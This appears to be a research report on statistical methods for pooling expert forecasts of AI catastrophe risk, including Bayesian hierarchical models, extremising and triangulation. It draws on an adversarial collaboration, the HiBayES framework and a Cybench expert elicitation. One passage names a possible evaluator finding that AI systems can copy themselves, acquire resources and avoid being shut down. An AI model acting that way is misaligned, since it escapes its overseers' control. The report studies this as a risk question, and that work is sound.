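*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eleven of the 22 participants, the "sceptics", had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

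The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a member of the concerned group, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

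The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Persuasion doesn't explain all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants and researchers collected about 250 possible events by 2030 that might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to only 21.5 percentage points.

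The groups disagreed more about the longer run. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the median sceptic said 90%, the median concerned participant 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

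### What each average means

Write p₁ to pₙ for the experts' probabilities. The arithmetic mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The equally weighted average of the two groups' medians is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks that one group is right but can't tell which, because they see a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging in a similar case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no reason to trust either one more.

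The geometric mean of odds works with odds, o = p/(1−p), instead of probabilities:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The odds are 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.0012 for the sceptics. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 1.7%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining and eliciting beliefs, shows that if the experts started from the same prior, the pooled figure is what a hypothetical expert would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. The rule therefore makes sense when the experts have mostly the same evidence but differ about how strong it is.

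Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of combining knowledge. One of its faults is that the result depends on whether the analyst pools the experts' numbers before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a test gives a result that is four times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The concerned group's 20% becomes 50% and the sceptics' 0.12% becomes 0.48%, so the arithmetic mean is 25%. Pooling first and then updating the 10% mean gives 31%. The geometric mean of odds gives 6.5% in either order.

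But the geometric mean can also mislead when a harm is divided into separate causes, because the pooled probabilities may not add up to the total the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe from misuse and 0.1% to one from loss of control, a second expert gives the reverse, and only one of the two catastrophes can happen. Both experts put the total at 10.1%, but the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04% for each cause, for a total of 2.1%.

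That lower total can be right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it. The geometric rule correctly gives about 95% to the third bed, while the arithmetic mean gives only 50%. In the AI example, 2.1% is reasonable if each expert has real evidence against the cause they rate at 0.1%, but far too low if they just haven't thought about that cause.

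The median is the middle answer, or the average of the two middle answers if the number of experts is even. It suits a panel in which most answers are sensible but a few may contain slips or wild guesses, because it doesn't matter how far out those answers are. It is less reliable for a panel in two camps, as the 22 final forecasts show:

| Rule | All 22 forecasts | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|
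| Arithmetic mean | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Median | 2.2% | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The two lowest forecasts were one in a million. One of these participants admitted to choosing the number of zeros with "very little in the way of logic", yet dropping these two forecasts more than doubles the geometric mean. The median jumps because no forecast lay between 2.4% and 9%. The arithmetic mean barely depends on the sceptics' forecasts, and would still be 11.7% if they had all answered zero.

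The choice of rule can change the decision, so an analyst can't choose one just because it is customary. Suppose a safeguard would prevent the catastrophe entirely and costs 5% of the loss the catastrophe would cause. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is 10%, but not if it is 1.7%.

For this panel, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend. The two groups spent eight weeks on the same arguments and still disagreed about how the world works, so an outsider is mainly unsure which worldview to trust. The median sceptic's answer of 0.12% implies less than a 1% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, because a 1% chance would by itself contribute 0.2%. An outsider who is less sure that the sceptics are right should end up well above 1.7%.

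### Separate evidence and extremising

Averages can be too cautious when experts have different evidence pointing the same way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Their average, 2/3, is right if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses, the two heads together raise the right answer to 3/4.

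Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled value further from a starting point, usually 50%. With L for the pooled log-odds, L₀ for the log-odds of the starting point and a for the strength of the correction, the formula is

extremised log-odds = L₀ + a × (L − L₀)

If the experts have exactly the same evidence, a should be 1, which changes nothing. If each expert's evidence is independent of the others' given the outcome, a should equal the number of experts. For real panels, a should be somewhere between these two values.

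Starting from 50% is only a convention. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that the starting point should be the base rate that everyone knew beforehand. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%, even though it is closer to 50%.

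The choice of starting point makes an enormous difference for rare events. With a = 2, extremising turns the AI panel's 1.7% into 0.03% if the starting point is 50%, and into 23% if it is 0.1%. No record of past catastrophes can show which starting point is right.

Shared evidence can even make the average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe two experts who begin with no idea how often borrowers default. Both know of the same borrower who defaulted. One expert also knows of a second default and puts the chance that the next borrower defaults at 75%. The other also knows of a borrower who repaid, and says 50%. The average is 62.5%, which is too high because averaging counts the shared default twice. Together the experts know of two defaults and one repayment, which justifies only 60%.

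Extremising therefore suits forecasters who have worked separately and from different sources. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) notes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremising, and *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need none. The participants in the AI project had little private evidence left to combine after eight weeks of shared reading and debate, so extremising their forecasts would be a mistake.

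### Which rules have predicted best

On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of odds does slightly better than the arithmetic mean and the median. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues that tested several rules on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean beat the other two, and an extremised version did better still. On 847 Metaculus questions, the average Brier scores were 0.116 for the geometric mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean, where lower is better. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores about twice as much as changing the rule did.

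The evidence for extremising is more mixed. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves, for one model of how forecasters share information, that moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. On the Metaculus questions, extremising with a = 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, from 0.370 to 0.386.

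These results may not hold for rare events. The rules barely differ when forecasts are near the middle of the scale. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 44.5%. The Metaculus comparison covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it didn't test answers such as one in a million. The Brier score also barely penalises errors in small probabilities, so a rule could score best over thousands of everyday questions and still be badly wrong about every rare event.

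Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their own method on less common events, using about a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. Their method, which starts from the base rate, predicted better than the usual rules. But it combined forecasts from computer models, and it was trained on a huge number of known outcomes, which an analyst of AI catastrophe doesn't have.

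### Averaging distributions or quantiles

For quantities such as the number of attackers, each expert gives a whole distribution, and there are two common ways to average these distributions. One is to average, for each possible value, the experts' probabilities that the quantity is lower. The other is to average the experts' values for each quantile, such as the 5th percentile.

Suppose one expert expects about 100 criminal groups and another about 200, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 10. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks, a mean of 150 and a 90% interval from 87 to 213. Averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve with the same mean but a 90% interval from 134 to 166.

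*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains why the first interval is so much wider. Averaging probabilities adds the experts' disagreement about the mean to the uncertainty each stated. Averaging quantiles replaces the two means with one in between, so the disagreement disappears from the result. In the example, each expert gives less than a 0.1% chance that the number lies anywhere between 134 and 166.

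The narrow result is reasonable if both experts have made ordinary errors in opposite directions and the truth probably lies between them. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantiles because the weather forecasts it combines were already well calibrated, and averaging their probabilities made the result too wide. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* describes a compromise from COVID-19 modelling that drops the most extreme probabilities at each value and averages the rest.

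For AI risk, averaging probabilities is a safer default than averaging quantiles. It gives a wider distribution, which partly corrects for overconfidence, because experts' intervals are usually too narrow. It also preserves the chance of extreme outcomes. In the example, the chance of more than 200 criminal groups is 25% if the analyst averages probabilities and less than one in a million with quantiles. SaferAI's cyber models in effect average probabilities, because each random draw takes all its values from a single expert.

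### When to report the groups separately

Pooling does little harm when the experts' answers form one cluster and the pooled number feeds into a larger calculation. For example, if nine experts put an attack step's success rate between 40% and 60%, any of the rules will do. If the answers still form two distant clusters after discussion, and the result depends mainly on the pooling rule or on whom the organisers invited, the analyst should report the groups separately instead of pooling them.

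The AI panel meets both conditions. The institute chose equal numbers of sceptics and concerned participants so that they could debate, not because expert opinion divides evenly. Giving sceptics three-quarters of the weight would lower the arithmetic mean of the two medians from 10% to 5.1%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.7% to 0.45%. Experts' scores on seed questions could in principle provide better weights, but the available scores are weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes in 2100.

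*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether one probability is the right summary. Suppose you know that one face of a die has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and reporting both limits shows how much you don't know. An AI risk estimate could have a lower and an upper limit in the same way. But a range as wide as 0.12% to 20% will often include some probabilities high enough to justify a safeguard and some too low.

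Decision-makers can deal with this by asking how much they would have to trust each group. The safeguard that costs 5% of the loss is worth buying if they give the concerned group's view at least a 25% chance of being right, since 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.12% is just over 5%. Sometimes they won't need to choose between the groups. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high", so the policies should be the same.

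## Building a Bayesian hierarchical model

A Bayesian hierarchical model can allow for the fact that some experts trained together, and can combine the panel's estimates with other evidence, such as a benchmark result or a year without incidents. A pooling rule can do neither, and treats the panel's answers the same way whatever the reasons for disagreement. In the hierarchical model, individual estimates vary around group values, which vary around a common value. The analyst's uncertainty about both kinds of variation affects the width of the final interval.

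### From the common value to one expert's answer

The model works in log-odds. Adding an error to a small probability could make it negative, but any log-odds converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Write y for the log-odds of the probability that one expert reports. Then

y = μ + g + u + e

The common value, μ, is what the analyst wants to estimate. The group's deviation, g, covers the effect of what its members share, such as a profession or an employer. The personal deviation, u, is the difference between one expert's real opinion and the group's. The reporting error, e, covers rounding, misreadings and day-to-day variation in the expert's answer. All three deviations follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviation τ for groups, σ for people and s for reporting error. Analysts often draw this model as a Bayesian network, with arrows from the common value to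 the groups and from the groups to the people.

For example, the common value might be −4.0 in log-odds, which is a probability of 1.8%. Security researchers as a group might be 0.7 higher, one of them might be 0.4 below the rest of the group, and that person's rounding might add 0.1. The expert's log-odds are then −3.6, a reported probability of 2.7%. The analyst sees only the 2.7% and has to infer the other values from many such answers.

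One answer per expert isn't enough to separate personal opinion from reporting error, because only their sum affects the answer. An analyst can separate them by asking each expert several related questions, or the same question again some weeks later. IDEA's two rounds don't serve this purpose, since the discussion between rounds is supposed to change people's minds. Without repeated answers, the simplest option is to merge the two terms.

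### Three sources that disagree

The groups can also be sources of evidence, such as an expert panel, an uplift experiment and an incident record. In an invented example, three sources give probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 6% for some harm, which are log-odds of −5.29, −3.89 and −2.75, each with a standard error of 0.4. If the analyst gives the common value a flat prior, which favours no log-odds over any other, the posterior is centred on the average of the three log-odds, −3.98, or a probability of 1.8%.

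The width of the interval depends on why the sources differ. With β for the standard deviation of any bias they all share, the variance of the common value is

(s² + τ²)/3 + β²

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sources differ only by sampling error | 0.23 | 1.2% to 2.9% |
| Sources also differ with τ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.55% to 6% |
| As above, with a shared bias of β = 1 | 1.18 | 0.2% to 16% |

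The first interval is implausible. If three sources measured the same thing with a standard error of 0.4, the chance of them disagreeing this much would be less than 1 in 10,000. Some of them must be measuring something slightly different, or have errors that the standard error doesn't cover. A τ of 1 means a typical source's odds differ from the common value by a factor of about 2.7.

The same model also gives an adjusted estimate for each source. One extreme would be to leave each source's figure alone, and the other would be to replace all three with 1.8%. Partial pooling lies between these. It moves each figure part of the way towards the common value:

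adjusted value = μ + w(y − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

With τ = 1, w is 0.86, so the 0.5% rises to 0.6% and the 6% falls to 5.1%. If the analyst thought that sources of this kind rarely differ much and set τ at 0.3, w would be 0.36, and the two figures would move to 1.2% and 2.8%. Estimates from noisier sources move further towards the common value. With τ = 1 and the common value still at 1.8%, an estimate of 6% with a standard error of 1 would fall to 3.3%. This adjustment matters most when the analyst needs a separate estimate for each group, such as the success rate of an attack against each type of company, and has little data on some of them.

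### Why a few groups say little about their variation

The analyst could try to estimate τ from the three sources' log-odds. Their standard deviation is 1.27, and sampling error explains only a small part of it, so the best guess for τ is about 1.2. But three values give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Assuming the values follow a bell curve, the table gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the observed one.

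| Number of groups | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the three sources, τ could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 8. Recruiting more experts into each group would barely narrow this range. With a hundred members per group, we could estimate each group's value precisely, but we would still be estimating τ from only three values.

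The prior on τ therefore has a large influence on the results. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, analysts commonly use half of a bell curve (a half-normal prior) or half of a t-distribution (a half-t prior), which gives large values more probability. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of errors by language models, uses a half-t prior with a scale of 2.5 for every standard deviation. The UK AI Security Institute's software for analysing benchmark results includes examples that use a half-normal prior with a scale of only 0.1.

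That second prior would be a poor choice for experts on AI catastrophe. The medians of the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%, are 5.3 apart in log-odds. An analyst can instead base the prior on how far groups have disagreed in earlier elicitations about similar questions. Each σ needs a prior too, but a panel of nine experts who answer several questions gives much more information about variation between people than between groups.

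### Shared bias

All the deviations so far differ between sources or people, so they tend to cancel as the number of answers grows. An error common to everyone does not. To include it, the analyst adds one more term, b, which takes the same value in every answer:

y = μ + b + g + u + e

The experts' answers can't show how large the shared bias b is. They will centre on −4 if the common value is −4 and there is no shared bias, if the common value is −5 and everybody is 1 too high, or if it is −3 and everybody is 1 too low. The data would look the same in all three cases, so with a flat prior on μ, the posterior for b is identical to its prior.

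Adding more sources doesn't reduce the uncertainty from shared bias. With a hundred sources instead of three, and τ still at 1, the interval without shared bias would shrink to between 1.5% and 2.3%, but with β = 1 it would still run from 0.3% to 12%.

The analyst has to set β using evidence from outside the data. Setting it to 1 means being 95% confident that the sources' shared error changes their odds by no more than a factor of seven in either direction. The best guide is the size of the errors that similar groups have shared on questions that now have answers. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which shows that large shared errors occur, although those forecasts concerned capability, not harm. If the analyst has reason to expect an error in one direction, the prior for b can be centred on a value other than zero. For example, expecting the sources to be 0.5 too low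 in log-odds would raise the central estimate from 1.8% to 3.0%.

Leaving b out amounts to setting β at zero, which is a much stronger claim than most analysts would be willing to make openly.

### Treating what experts say as data

The hierarchical model belongs to an older tradition in which a decision-maker treats an expert's statement as an imperfect measurement. The decision-maker starts with a prior, judges how biased and noisy each expert is likely to be, and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the experts' statements. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement* (Hartley, 2020) lists models by Robert Winkler (1981) and by Ali Mosleh and George Apostolakis (1986) among the early examples.

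In this approach, the analyst has to consider how far the experts' errors go together. If n experts have errors with the same standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0.5, nine experts give only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts gives more than two would. As the number of experts grows, the variance of their average approaches ρs², where s² is the variance of each expert's error. This limit is the variance of a bias shared by all the experts. Correlated errors and shared bias therefore describe the same problem, and an analyst who has allowed for one shouldn't add the other.

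The early models used conjugate priors, which keep the same mathematical shape after an update and so make the calculation easy. Hartley explains that this restricted what analysts could represent. The models were also sensitive to their inputs and harder to explain than an average, and few people used them. Newer models use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which a computer draws thousands of values from the posterior, so the analyst can choose a prior of almost any shape.

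### Hartley's method and Cooke's weights

Hartley's own method uses seed questions, as Cooke's does, but it corrects overconfident experts' estimates instead of giving them little or no weight. It first sorts the experts into groups whose best guesses on the seed questions are similar. The grouping is a practical substitute for asking experts whose ideas they share, since they may not know. The method then fits a curve to each expert's three values, with a separate width on each side of the median.

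The third step is to recalibrate each expert's limits. For each expert, the model estimates two inflation factors, one for each side of the median, from how often and how far the true answers fell outside the expert's limits. If an expert gives a median of 30 attacker groups with limits of 20 and 50, and both factors are 2, the limits move to 30 − 2 × 10 = 10 and 30 + 2 × 20 = 70. The model also partially pools these factors across experts, so a few unlucky answers don't lead to an extreme correction.

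Finally, a three-level model combines the corrected distributions. In it, experts' estimates vary around a value for their group, and the group values vary around a common value. The model therefore gives less weight to four experts who think alike than to four who reached the same answer by different reasoning.

Cooke's and Hartley's methods treated the experts differently in a study of the likely effects of a large volcanic eruption. The true answers to the seed questions fell outside the experts' 90% intervals 64% of the time. Cooke's method excluded 11 of the 14 experts, while Hartley's kept all 14, in three groups of four and two groups of one, and gave much wider intervals. The two methods' medians were still close in this study, as they were in most of the 20 studies in which Hartley compared them.

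Hartley tested the method on 28 of the studies in Cooke's database, setting aside about a fifth of each study's seed questions and using the rest to predict them. Repeating this for every possible choice of questions gave 2,706 comparisons. On average, Hartley's method was better calibrated in 20 of the 28 studies, while Cooke's weights gave more informative distributions in 26. When the calibration and informativeness scores were multiplied together, Cooke's weights scored higher in about two-thirds of the comparisons.

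Cooke's method is designed to maximise the product, so this last result is slightly biased towards it. Hartley also used the same vague priors throughout, and informed priors might have done better. For AI risk, good calibration usually matters more than narrow intervals, which favours Hartley's method.

Two features limit its use for AI. The recalibration requires all the quantities to be on a similar scale, but a cyber risk model mixes probabilities, numbers of attackers and dollar amounts. The method also always produces a distribution with a single peak. If a panel is split between 20% and 0.12%, that peak could be at a value that nobody on the panel believes.

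### Adding benchmark results and experiments

Benchmark results also have levels, since an AI system may make several attempts at a task, and each task belongs to a subdomain within a broader domain. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing such results. The framework models the log-odds of success with a deviation for each AI system, domain and subdomain, and uses partial pooling at every level.

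In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives an overall score of 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES estimates the overall rate at about two-thirds, midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both. An analyst estimating the risk of cyberattacks should probably use the coding figure instead of either overall score.

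Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can create false confidence. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI systems on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks produced either ten successes or ten failures. If every task did so, the ten attempts would contain no more information than one, and an analyst who counted 1,650 independent results would report a standard error about a third of the right size. HiBayES avoids this by giving each task its own success rate.

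In the framework, Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI systems as equally good if the 95% interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. This rule needs caution because a system with only ten attempts will have a very wide interval, which may contain another system's narrow one just because so little is known about the first system. By the same reasoning, a small uplift experiment would count as evidence that AI gives no uplift.

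Experiments on people fit the same structure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which some novices had a language model and others had only the internet. The researchers fitted models with and without partial pooling across the five tasks, and chose a hierarchical one with a term for each participant's skill because it was better at predicting results left out of the fitting.

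None of this measures how far success in a test carries over to real attacks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises HiBayES for assuming that test data represent real use without modelling what real use consists of. In a risk model, the analyst can allow for this gap by giving indirect evidence a larger source deviation. If an estimate based on benchmarks has a standard error of 0.2, but the analyst thinks its distance from the real risk has a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate should get about half the weight of an expert panel with a standard error of 0.4 and a source deviation of 1, even though it looks twice as precise.

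### Incident counts and years without an event

For counts of events, the model uses the log of the yearly rate instead of log-odds. With a single rate and no groups, the posterior can be calculated by hand using a conjugate prior. A Gamma prior for the rate with parameters a and b has mean a/b. After k events in T years, the posterior is a Gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + T.

A prior with a = 1 and b = 10 implies an expected rate of 0.10 catastrophes a year, or one every ten years. After four years without a catastrophe, the parameters become 1 and 14, and the expected rate falls to 0.071. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next four years falls from 29% to 22%. With a more confident prior that has the same mean, a = 5 and b = 50, the expected rate would fall only to 0.093. For tests that an AI system either passes or fails, a Beta prior works in much the same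 way, with the analyst adding the passes to one parameter and the failures to the other. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this method to graded answers.

Because AI systems were weaker in earlier years, an analyst can count the latest year in full and give each earlier year half the weight of the year after it. The four years then count as 1.9 years, and the expected rate falls only to 0.084.

An analyst can also easily count the years without a catastrophe twice. Experts who give a prior in 2026 already know that no AI catastrophe has happened, so updating their prior on the same four years would lower the estimate too far. The analyst should either ask for a prior that ignores the recent record, which experts may find hard to give, or update only on what happens after the elicitation.

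Under-reporting is a problem for smaller incidents. If a share r of events becomes public, the public count reflects r times the true rate. Six public incidents in two years imply a true rate of six a year if half become public, and twelve a year if a quarter do. As with shared bias, the count alone can't separate r from the true rate, so the model needs a prior on r or separate evidence about it.

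Two independent lists of incidents can supply that evidence. If one contains 40 incidents, another contains 30, and 12 appear on both, the first list includes 40% of the second. If it also includes about 40% of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. But if both lists rely on the same news reports, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

### From Cybench tasks to probabilities

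A SaferAI pilot study from March 2025 was an early attempt to combine benchmark results with expert judgement using Bayesian methods. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looked at one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware. Professional forecasters estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

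The experts met online for two hours and followed the IDEA protocol. For each of five Cybench tasks, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest that its AI system could solve. The researchers measured difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken. Nine experts took part in two separate discussion groups, but two left early and two others had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. These are the averages of their final estimates:

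| Fastest human time for the task | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues then used Markov chain Monte Carlo to fit a smooth curve through the estimates, so that an analyst can read off a probability for any level of difficulty. In this method, which they call Bayesian interpolation, tasks on which the experts disagreed more have less influence on the curve. They concluded that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a system able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The paper doesn't give the priors or the curve's equation, so nobody else can check how much the result depends on them.

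The curve also has no separate level for the two groups, although most of the disagreement was between them. Group A thought a system that could solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that success on isolated puzzles was weak evidence that a system could help with the messy work of building real malware. The organisers had placed colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, so the gap probably arose partly from the discussions, which drew each group towards its own argument.

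This makes the five answers closer to two opinions than to five. If the analyst treats the answers on the hardest task as independent, the 95% interval for the common value is 35–79%. A hierarchical model with τ = 1 between groups widens it to 24–83%. With only two groups, the analyst can't tell from the data whether 1 is the right value for τ. A larger study could use more discussion groups instead of adding people to each one.

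### How far AI risk research uses these models

Hierarchical models are now fairly common in research that measures AI systems, as HiBayES and the biology trial show, but they have not yet had much influence on estimates of harm. Touzet and colleagues recommend treating expert estimates as priors and updating them with test results, and they call Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk. But they don't describe any of the quantification attempts they survey as hierarchical. SaferAI's later cyber risk models don't estimate separate levels for people and groups or include a shared bias.

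One likely reason is that the panels are small. With nine experts and no natural groups, a full model can do little more than take a careful average, although it does make the assumptions about τ and β explicit. A full model is more useful when several panels answer the same questions, or when an analyst wants to combine a panel with an experiment and an incident count.

### Checking the model

The first check is whether several sequences of draws, started from different points, settle on the same distribution. R-hat, a standard measure of this, should be very close to 1. In one study with only four experts and seven seed questions, Hartley's method failed to settle, and its predictions were very badly calibrated.

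In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws values from the priors before using any data, to see what they imply. Luettgau and colleagues give the overall log-odds a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is sensible for a benchmark score, because it puts 95% of the probability on scores between 12% and 88%. Using the same prior for a catastrophe would be a serious mistake. With τ = 1 and no shared bias, it would raise the estimate based on the three invented sources from 1.8% to 5.4%. A standard deviation of 10 implies a 65% chance that the probability is below 1% or above 99%, so it is less cautious than it looks.

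After fitting the model, the analyst runs a posterior predictive check by using the model to generate artificial data and comparing them with the real data. If the model for the three sources allows only for sampling error, it predicts that another source would fall between about 0.8% and 4.4%. Two of the three real sources lie outside that range, so the model is wrong. This check can't detect a shared bias, because a model with the wrong μ and a matching error in b would generate the same artificial data.

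The last step is to vary the priors and see how much the answer changes. The table shows the three-source calculation repeated with no shared bias and three priors on τ.

| Prior on τ | 95% interval for the common value |
|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 1.1% to 3.0% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.4% to 8% |
| Half-t with 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 0.1% to 21% |

Every row has the same data and centre. The first prior is so strong that three sources can't overcome it, even though they plainly disagree. The third prior gives real weight to the possibility that groups differ by factors of thousands, which may be too generous for people who have read the same evidence. An analyst with no better information could reasonably choose the second, but should publish all three intervals.

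The analyst should also vary β. With τ fixed at 1, the interval is 0.4% to 8% if β is 0.5, and 0.03% to 53% if β is 2. To get a narrower interval, the analyst needs evidence about the shared bias, which asking more experts of the same kind won't provide.

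## Triangulating between kinds of evidence

A different kind of evidence can sometimes reveal an error that all the experts share. Triangulation means comparing lines of evidence whose likely errors differ, to see which conclusion they all support. Epidemiologists use it because they often can't run the decisive experiment. For example, they can't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they have to rely on several imperfect studies.

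Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016) set out rules for this in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*. The studies must address the same causal question, and their main sources of bias must be unrelated. For each study, the researchers name the main biases and, where they can, the direction in which each would push the result. Ideally, at least two of the studies have biases that push in opposite directions.

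Research on breastfeeding shows how this works. In Britain, mothers who breastfeed tend to be better off, so a simple comparison will exaggerate the benefits to their children. Brion, Lawlor and colleagues (2011) compared British children with children from Pelotas in Brazil, where breastfeeding had little connection with income. Breastfed children had higher IQs in both places, but they had lower blood pressure and body mass only in Britain. The effect on IQ is therefore more likely to be real, while the differences in blood pressure and body mass probably reflect family income. A large randomised trial in Belarus had already produced similar results.

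Researchers should state the direction of each bias before they see the results, because it is easy to think of a bias afterwards that explains away an unwelcome number. If a method that probably overstates a risk gives 3% and one that probably understates it gives 1%, the truth is likely to lie between them. If both methods overstate the risk, the truth is probably below 1%. If the method expected to overstate the risk gives 1% and the one expected to understate it gives 3%, the analyst has misjudged a bias or the methods are measuring different things.

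### Multiplying likelihoods to estimate climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have used a formal version of triangulation to estimate climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. For most of the forty years before 2020, the usual range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed that range by combining three lines of evidence.

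The first kind of evidence was the physics of processes such as the response of clouds to warming. The second was the warming since the nineteenth century, and the third was the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age. Each has a weakness. Studies of clouds depend on models and short satellite records. The historical record is hard to interpret because air pollution hid some of the warming. Scientists have to infer ancient temperatures from traces such as the chemistry of sediments.

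Write S for the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the three lines of evidence. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E₁, E₂, E₃) ∝ P(S) × P(E₁ | S) × P(E₂ | S) × P(E₃ | S)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for every possible S, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A value of S that fits even one of the three lines of evidence badly loses most of its probability, so the probability concentrates on values that fit all three. Sherwood and colleagues put a 66% probability on a sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9°C.

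Multiplying exaggerates the strength of the evidence if the lines of evidence share an error. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that climate sensitivity is very high, and each of three lines of evidence is half as probable if the sensitivity is very high as if it is not. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.5³ = 0.031, which is a probability of 3%. If two of the lines depend on the same faulty climate model, they should count as one, and the probability is 6%. If all three depend on it, the probability is 11%.

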